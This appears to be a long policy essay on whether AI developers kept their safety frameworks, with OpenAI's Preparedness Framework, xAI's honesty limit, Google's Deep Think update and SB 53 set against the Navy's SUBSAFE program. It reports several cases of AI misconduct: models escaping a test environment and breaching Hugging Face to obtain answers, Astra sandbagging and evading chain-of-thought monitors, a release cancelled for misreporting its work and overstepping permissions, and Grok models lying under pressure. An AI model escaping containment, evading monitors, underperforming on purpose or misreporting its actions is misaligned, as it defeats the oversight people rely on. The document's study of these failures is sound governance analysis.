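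By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Few of the organizations in the older cases could have undone a mistake so easily. Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned trial phases with volunteers. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user tests looked good.

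### The wording of a safeguard

The Preparedness Framework is stricter than the process that let the flattering update through, but it covers fewer dangers. OpenAI first published it in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It covers three kinds of AI ability that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself.

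Each kind has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do. Top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees management's decisions.

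On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. For such a model, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale use inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend and might deceive its users or sabotage research.

OpenAI did not put safeguards of that standard in place. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, acknowledged that OpenAI was monitoring internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate to prevent harm. In a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions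 without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

This reading has some basis in the text, since the framework describes the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But its required safeguards include no such condition. A stronger point against OpenAI is that the framework lists a model's inability to act autonomously among its examples of arguments the company could make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. So if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, the natural course under the framework was to present the evidence in a formal report on its safeguards, instead of treating the requirement as if it didn't apply.

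OpenAI also treated two uncertain abilities differently. It couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber ability, so it treated that ability as present. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy, but it treated that ability as absent, relying on substitute tests and expert judgment. The system card itself contains some evidence of long-range autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model, found it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This falls short of OpenAI's definition, but it is close enough that a cautious reader would want a better test.

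The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law and that the model had gone through its full testing and review. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

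The critics have the better reading of the rule, but no independent body settles such disputes before a model goes on sale, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case. This is the more lasting problem, because it left OpenAI to interpret a rule it had written itself. OpenAI published its reinterpretation on the day of the release, and only OpenAI knows whether the intended meaning it described was the original one.

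### From an escape to a pause

OpenAI's confidence about autonomy later looked misplaced. In July 2026 two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. They reportedly worked without human direction for days.

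OpenAI had already noticed that persistence could be a problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time of the Hugging Face incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. But the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Testers also deliberately lower a model's safeguards in such tests, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. As with NASA's leak test, the test increased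 the danger it was meant to check.

Several experts thought that the models had crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI gave no direct answer when Nolan (2026) asked about this for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the experts but saw some room for dispute. One version of the threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough. OpenAI has since described a later model, Astra, as its first at Critical, so it evidently decided that the earlier ones had not reached the threshold.

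Astra had no part in the incident. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on new test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

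OpenAI stopped several things at different times, and news coverage often treated them as one event. The table draws on OpenAI's posts of August 7 and August 18 and its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Right after the July incident | Case by case, under new controls |
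| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | After the July incident | Two weeks later |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | August 7 | As each piece of work met them; many were still waiting on August 18 |
| The largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | Before August 18 | August 28 |
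| Some smaller experimental runs | Not published | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and used the time to strengthen the systems in which it trains models. That pause drew the most attention. The finding about Astra's abilities led to a narrower pause, which applied only to work that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI never stopped developing Astra altogether.

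OpenAI did not estimate what the delay cost. Its August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says only that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." OpenAI did estimate that ongoing monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, so a test that keeps 1,000 chips busy needs roughly another 200 for monitoring. The percentage happens to match the 2023 pledge, but that pledge was a share of a much larger total and was for long-term research rather than monitoring.

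That money pays for automated detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as NASA's rules did before the Challenger call.

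### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

In a post on September 1, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also announced in the post that its safeguards were already good enough for a release, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore applied the designation that should trigger a halt only when it believed it had met the conditions for ending a halt.

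This sequence is defensible. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had begun specifying them on August 7, when it still knew only that it couldn't rule out the ability. It was also stricter in the meantime than it had been with GPT-5.3-Codex. But in February, OpenAI had treated a model as High simply because it couldn't rule out that level. The same rule would have required it in August to treat Astra as Critical at once and explain why it could continue with any of the work.

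OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, though it made no firm promise. On August 18 it was still planning that update, and its September posts on Astra's designation and release do not mention a new version. The company had foreseen that its rules for Critical models would need more work, but Astra arrived before it had finished that work.

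OpenAI released Astra on fairly strict terms. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. It monitored every use of Astra with tools, and accepted that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modeled on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards went after off-limits targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

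OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also admitted a weakness in the company's monitoring. The monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to hide deliberately poor performance on a test, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when instructed to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is reassuring about how Astra tends to behave, but the monitors are there in case it behaves worse than the tests suggest.

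Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was erring on the side of caution (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, found that most outside experts welcomed the pause. One of the exceptions, the security specialist John Strand, said that AI companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards without adopting them themselves.

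### A missing risk rating

On September 14 Fortune reported a new complaint by the Midas Project, which alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times that year. The complaint concerned a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company had published in May to meet its legal obligations. The framework describes four kinds of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It defines risk tiers from one to three for each kind except manipulation.

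*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the models it had released since then, including Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

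The missing tier hardly matters for cyber offense. Tier three and Critical have almost word for word the same definition, so anyone who knows that Astra is Critical also knows its tier. The missing tier matters more for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for that risk. A model in tier two for loss of control matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI had just reported that Astra could sometimes evade detection, so readers had good reason to want a rating.

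OpenAI has some defense. It committed to using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It said it would document its assessments in a report and publish details when a model launched, but it didn't expressly promise to publish the tier. But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers for every kind of risk when it decides whether a model is safe enough. If it did that for Astra, it could easily have published the result, and if it didn't, the Midas Project is probably right.

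### A release that OpenAI canceled

Two weeks later OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for reasons unrelated to either framework's highest level. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it more often continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

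Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and having it persist through obstacles. A company that measured only how many tasks a model completed might have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement. In 2025, despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI had released a model that users liked. It then promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release. This time it kept that promise, although there is no public evidence that the earlier episode influenced the decision.

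The cancellation was also easier than it may sound. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or oversteps its instructions, so the fault would have hurt OpenAI too, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. Pearl thinks the product was faulty and credits OpenAI for not shipping it.

### Why OpenAI acted this time

OpenAI applied much the same rules in February and August of 2026, but it read them narrowly in February and cautiously in August. The biggest difference was the incident in July. A model escaping its developer's controls had been a possibility that OpenAI could discuss in a note in a safety report, but now another company had suffered a break-in and the whole industry knew about it. Altman gave a further reason in an interview quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. He said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and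 that he thought it was "a good time to slow down."

OpenAI also had a stronger incentive to be cautious than DuPont, where the harm fell on the plant's neighbors. A model that can break out of a test environment can attack OpenAI's own network too, and customers are unlikely to trust a company that can't contain its products. OpenAI therefore stood to benefit considerably from stricter isolation and monitoring, even if it ignored the risk to everyone else. This makes the pause weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that fell mainly on outsiders.

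OpenAI could measure the problem, which helped. A working attack on a well-protected browser is hard to dispute, whereas in February the company had no good test of long-range autonomy and could more easily reach the convenient answer. The framework probably helped too. It gave staff a definition of Critical that they had not written with Astra in mind, and the company announced its finding within a day. Without that threshold, the company might have treated the same results as just another impressive score.

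The pause was also short, and OpenAI could see how it would end. It released the model less than four weeks after the August 7 announcement and spent that time fixing its security and training. OpenAI kept its most valuable new product, whereas Polaroid's managers would have had to give up their film profits permanently. OpenAI has not yet faced a case in which it could find no adequate safeguard and had to withhold a finished model while its rivals sold theirs.

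Nobody had to force the decision on the company's leaders, either. Altman spoke publicly in favor of slowing down, so employees who wanted caution were agreeing with their chief executive. Under the framework, management could have rejected a recommendation to pause, just as OpenAI's leaders reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips. Nobody outside the company had the authority to stop the work.

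## xAI, Google and the record across the industry

Anthropic and OpenAI have both missed or reworded commitments, but two companies are too few to tell how common this is. xAI and Google, which also signed the Seoul commitments, provide two more cases. Anyone can check the xAI case by comparing two published numbers. The Google case is a dispute over whether an update was big enough to need new tests.

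### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. By the Seoul deadline in February 2025, xAI (2025) had published only a draft framework. It applied to future models that the company had not begun to develop, and xAI promised an updated version within three months. The company missed that deadline, May 10, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The finished framework came out on August 20, about three months late by xAI's own schedule.

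In that document xAI (2025) set a numerical limit, which few developers do. It would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Testers give the model a reason to lie, for instance by telling it to defend a company against a true accusation. In a separate conversation, they ask about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. They count the answer under pressure as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer contradicts them. The limit is generous, and xAI made no exception for any kind of model.

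Six days later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied on 71.9 percent of the questions. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety summary published with the model, xAI said the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It suggested that the results might be partly due to its safety training, which had taught the model to answer every request that wasn't clearly for something prohibited. The card does not mention the limit.

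Gallagher says xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. That would be a reinterpretation of the rule, but xAI didn't make the argument in the card, so outsiders can't tell whether its staff overlooked a rule less than a week old or decided to ignore it. The Information quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, as saying that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly", which is a little unfair because xAI published the score itself.

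The reason xAI gave is weak. In the same card, it acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, which was why it had run the test. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk with coding agents, because they take actions as well as answer questions. xAI could have argued more convincingly that MASK is a poor measure of the risk of losing control, since a model that lies because of its instructions is being obedient, which is different from deceiving its developers for its own purposes. But in that case, xAI should have changed the rule before the release.

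xAI went over the limit again in September with Grok 4 Fast. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 47 percent of the questions when it reasoned before answering and 63 percent when it didn't, and customers could use either mode. Adding a short instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21 and 54 percent. xAI wrote in one passage that it had adopted such an instruction and in another that the deployed version had none. A month earlier, it had stated in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users.

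Later models did better. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49 percent, just under the limit, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 27 percent, though on a modified version of the test. xAI (2025) kept the limit when it updated the framework at the end of December to comply with California's SB 53. Six months later xAI (2026) removed it, along with a second limit on how often its models could answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework now contains no numerical threshold, and xAI promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable".

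The timing of the change isn't especially suspicious, because the most recent score was well under the limit. But the new text makes it harder for outsiders to show that xAI has broken its rule. In August 2025, anyone could see that it had by reading two short documents.

### Google's updated reasoning mode

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. It has committed to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

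The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said that it had also done extra safety testing, which had found no reason to hold the update back. Google followed the update a week later with a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described this model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out the same month.

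Google's first answer therefore seems to have been wrong. The second may well be true, and if so, Google probably kept its promise, which, as Gallagher quotes it, covered running evaluations but not publishing them before a release. A higher score on puzzles also doesn't mean that a model is better at making weapons. But for a week people were using a model whose published safety results were apparently its predecessor's. Boeing had made a similar substitution when it cited a military tanker's record as evidence for the 737 MAX.

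Google had been late with its documents before, releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card. It told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that one was "forthcoming" but still hadn't published it a week later. Fortune noted that OpenAI had also published the safety report for its Deep Research model weeks late. Such delays are easy to spot and usually harmless, but they keep outsiders from examining the evidence until people are already using the model.

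### Three scorecards

Nobody seems to have calculated the share of promises that AI developers break. Three research groups have scored many companies, but each measured something slightly different.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

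In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the text of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence the institute had collected up to June 3. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblowing policies. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

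| Scorecard | What it scores | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Average, 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median, 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Policies and conduct of 9 companies, on a scale up to 4.3 | Anthropic, 2.66 (C+) | Median, 0.88 (D-) | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

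The 53 percent may understate how well companies kept their promises to the White House, because they had agreed to publish proof for only one commitment, on public reporting. The lowest average, 17 percent, was for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Other scores are too generous. Wang and colleagues found that many companies earned full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images because they make no models that generate them.

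Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their written commitments, not on whether they kept them. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score only 54 percent, but that is three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision.

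These scores also reflect their authors' views about what safety requires. Stelling and colleagues wrote their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their standard from earlier work by some of the same people. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk from AI. It grades companies partly on whether they answered its own survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the graders share the institute's concerns.

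Mistral, the French developer that came last in the index, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their weights openly. Its customers decide how to deploy its models and can build in the controls they need. Mistral also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The objection about open weights is partly fair for indicators that test a product's built-in safeguards. It doesn't explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, had no published safety framework when the institute collected its evidence. The institute also found none from Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai.

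A larger problem is that disclosing more raises a company's score under these methods but would lower it under a count of broken promises. Outsiders caught xAI because it had published both a limit and a score above it. A company that published neither would do badly in the index, but nobody could accuse it of exceeding its limit. Anthropic's framework scores highest in two of the three scorecards, yet the company also has one of the longest public lists of lapses and revisions, probably in part because it publishes so much.

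One of the index's findings is hard to attribute to disclosure. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

### What California made binding

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turned part of this voluntary system into law from January 2026. It applies to developers of the largest models and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and if they change it substantially, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing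 over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

Employees who work on these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. These rules address career risk more directly than anything in the voluntary commitments, but they would not help an engineer who is worried about a product and doesn't work on its safety.

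Only California's attorney general can seek the law's fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. By the rule that explains why DuPont didn't build an incinerator, a fine of that size would hardly affect whether a company delays a major release.

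The total could be larger because it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues note. If a court treated each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, a month would cost about $30 million. A company might also fear that an official finding would hurt its reputation or a share offering. But as of early December 2026 the attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a public case under the law, even after the Midas Project's complaints over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra.

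The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises only to keep risk acceptable can almost always argue that it has kept its promise, which is harder to do after promising a dishonesty rate below 50 percent. xAI kept its 50 percent limit for the first six months in which the law applied and then dropped it. The legal advantage was foreseeable, but xAI's motive isn't public, and it was also adapting the framework to European rules at the time.

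Gallagher proposes having somebody else write the standards. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules that companies must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could set minimum requirements for auditors to check. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lighter approach, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to choose the best standards. An expert board could revise its standards faster than a legislature could, but it would still need people who understand the newest models, and many of them work for the companies.

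The federal government may still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt them. According to Gallagher, the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a preemption law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in effect.

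### Rules for every developer

Many people inside the companies argue that no developer can be careful alone without losing ground to competitors. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of safety work. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it loses some to the other. So each gains by releasing now, whatever the other does, even if both would rather that everyone waited. A rule binding both would solve the problem, but neither can impose one on the other.

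In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had by then expressed support for being able to slow down or pause. But they would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

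In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

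David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. This suspicion is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can afford outside testing much more easily than a new competitor can. In October, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

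A proposal can be good even if it benefits the company making it. DuPont stood to gain from international limits on CFCs, and the limits still helped protect the ozone layer. A more useful test is how much each rule would burden the company proposing it. The waiting period would most burden whoever has the strongest model, which could easily be Anthropic. Overriding state laws would save Anthropic trouble, so that part of its bill deserves more suspicion.

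On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. Developers could agree, for example, not to go below a set perplexity on a shared set of texts until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

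Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he doubted that the measure would work, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. They could then all stay within the agreed limit while their models became more dangerous.

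## The US Navy's submarine safety program

SUBSAFE is the US Navy's submarine safety program, which the Columbia investigators held up as an example to NASA. The Navy created it after a submarine sank with faults that Navy inspectors had begun to find.

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that testing not delay the ship. They found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more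 than 400 joints could have been bad, but the submarine went back to sea.

One or more joints probably gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked the flow.

The investigators also asked why the faults existed and found that records of the work and materials were incomplete or missing, according to *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents. The investigators concluded that the Navy's risk management had not kept up with its submarines' capabilities. The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss and issued its requirements that December.

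### A narrow rule with strict evidence

SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep the sea out of its hull, control a flood and get back to the surface. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes the program easier to accept, because the extra work applies only to parts that matter in a flood. The Navy marks those parts on diagrams, and workers are responsible for knowing whether the rules apply to their job.

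The Navy requires "objective quality evidence" for these parts, which means a statement of fact based on an observation, measurement or test that someone else can verify. For a weld, the file might show that the metal was the right alloy, that the welder had qualified in that procedure, and that the joint passed an X-ray. The people who did the work sign for it. The Navy won't certify even a perfect weld without this evidence. It also doesn't accept estimates of how likely a part is to fail, because usually nobody can verify them.

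A submarine has to stay certified for its whole life. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must record the work and the standard it has to meet, then sign for the work and the tests that restore the system. The Navy calls this re-entry control.

### One request to depart from the rules

SUBSAFE splits authority among three offices. The program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides which designs are acceptable, and the program manager can choose only from those designs. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE, audits everyone's compliance, and can challenge the other two.

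In a hypothetical case, a submarine is near the end of an overhaul when an inspector finds that a new valve on a seawater pipe isn't made of the alloy the rules require. The right valve would take four months to arrive, and the program manager wants to sail next week.

If the problem is significant, headquarters must receive a first report within 24 hours, including the apparent cause and what the shipyard has done about it. The program manager cannot waive the requirement. An engineer with formal authority over this kind of equipment makes that decision, and must identify the risk, discuss it with the program manager and the safety office, and answer for the outcome. The engineer may approve the departure if tests show that the alloy is strong enough and resists corrosion, and the approval goes into the submarine's permanent file. Without such tests, the engineer has little basis for approving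 the alloy.

Even after a valve is approved, the program manager must present the whole file to a senior certifying official before the submarine can go to sea. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. The official must discuss any dissent, and any participant can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The technical authority makes the final decision about the rule, but none of the three offices can by itself send out a submarine that departs from it. At NASA, by contrast, Lawrence Mulloy could waive his own constraint on shuttle launches.

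NASA knew about the Navy's system before it lost Columbia. An interim report dated December 20, 2002, six weeks before the shuttle broke up, found that the submarine program made minimal use of waivers and checked compliance independently of its program managers (NASA, 2002). The report, written with the Navy's help, suggested that NASA consider checking compliance the same way.

The Navy's offices were less separate than this description suggests. In 2003 one official certified submarines after major overhauls and also headed the directorate that contained both the safety office and the technical representative in the room. Sullivan's office, outside that directorate, had final authority over the technical rules. Leveson writes that the arrangement works only because top management supports it. When program managers complain that they can't deliver a submarine under the rules, the rules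 still apply.

### Audits and a yearly reminder

People in SUBSAFE became complacent too. In the mid-1980s, after several certified components broke down, the Navy reviewed the whole program and found that they had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of firm requirements. Sullivan blamed complacency "fostered by past success". The loss of Challenger during the review made it more urgent.

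Until 1986 the Navy audited individual submarines but not the organizations that built and maintained them. It then began auditing those organizations, including its own headquarters, every two years. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about four-fifths of whom come from other SUBSAFE sites, so they know the work and can take good ideas back to their own sites. Auditors must base each finding on a clear violation or label it a suggested improvement. The purpose of the audits is to make submarines safer, and auditors do not grade individuals.

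Every year, headquarters staff from apprentices to admirals attend training about Thresher. They watch a film about the loss and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training is sensible because any successful safety program leaves its staff with little experience of the accidents it prevents. An engineer who was 25 in 2003 had never lived through a year in which the Navy lost a submarine, and without the training would have had little reason to expect a loss.

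It is hard to say how well the training works. Leveson quotes an admiral's story about skeptical NASA visitors who picked a sailor at random and asked him about SUBSAFE. The sailor, a machinist's mate, explained it completely and correctly. But this is one anecdote from an admiral who was proud of the program.

### How much does the record prove?

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Nearly fifty years after SUBSAFE began, Leveson reported that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the program.

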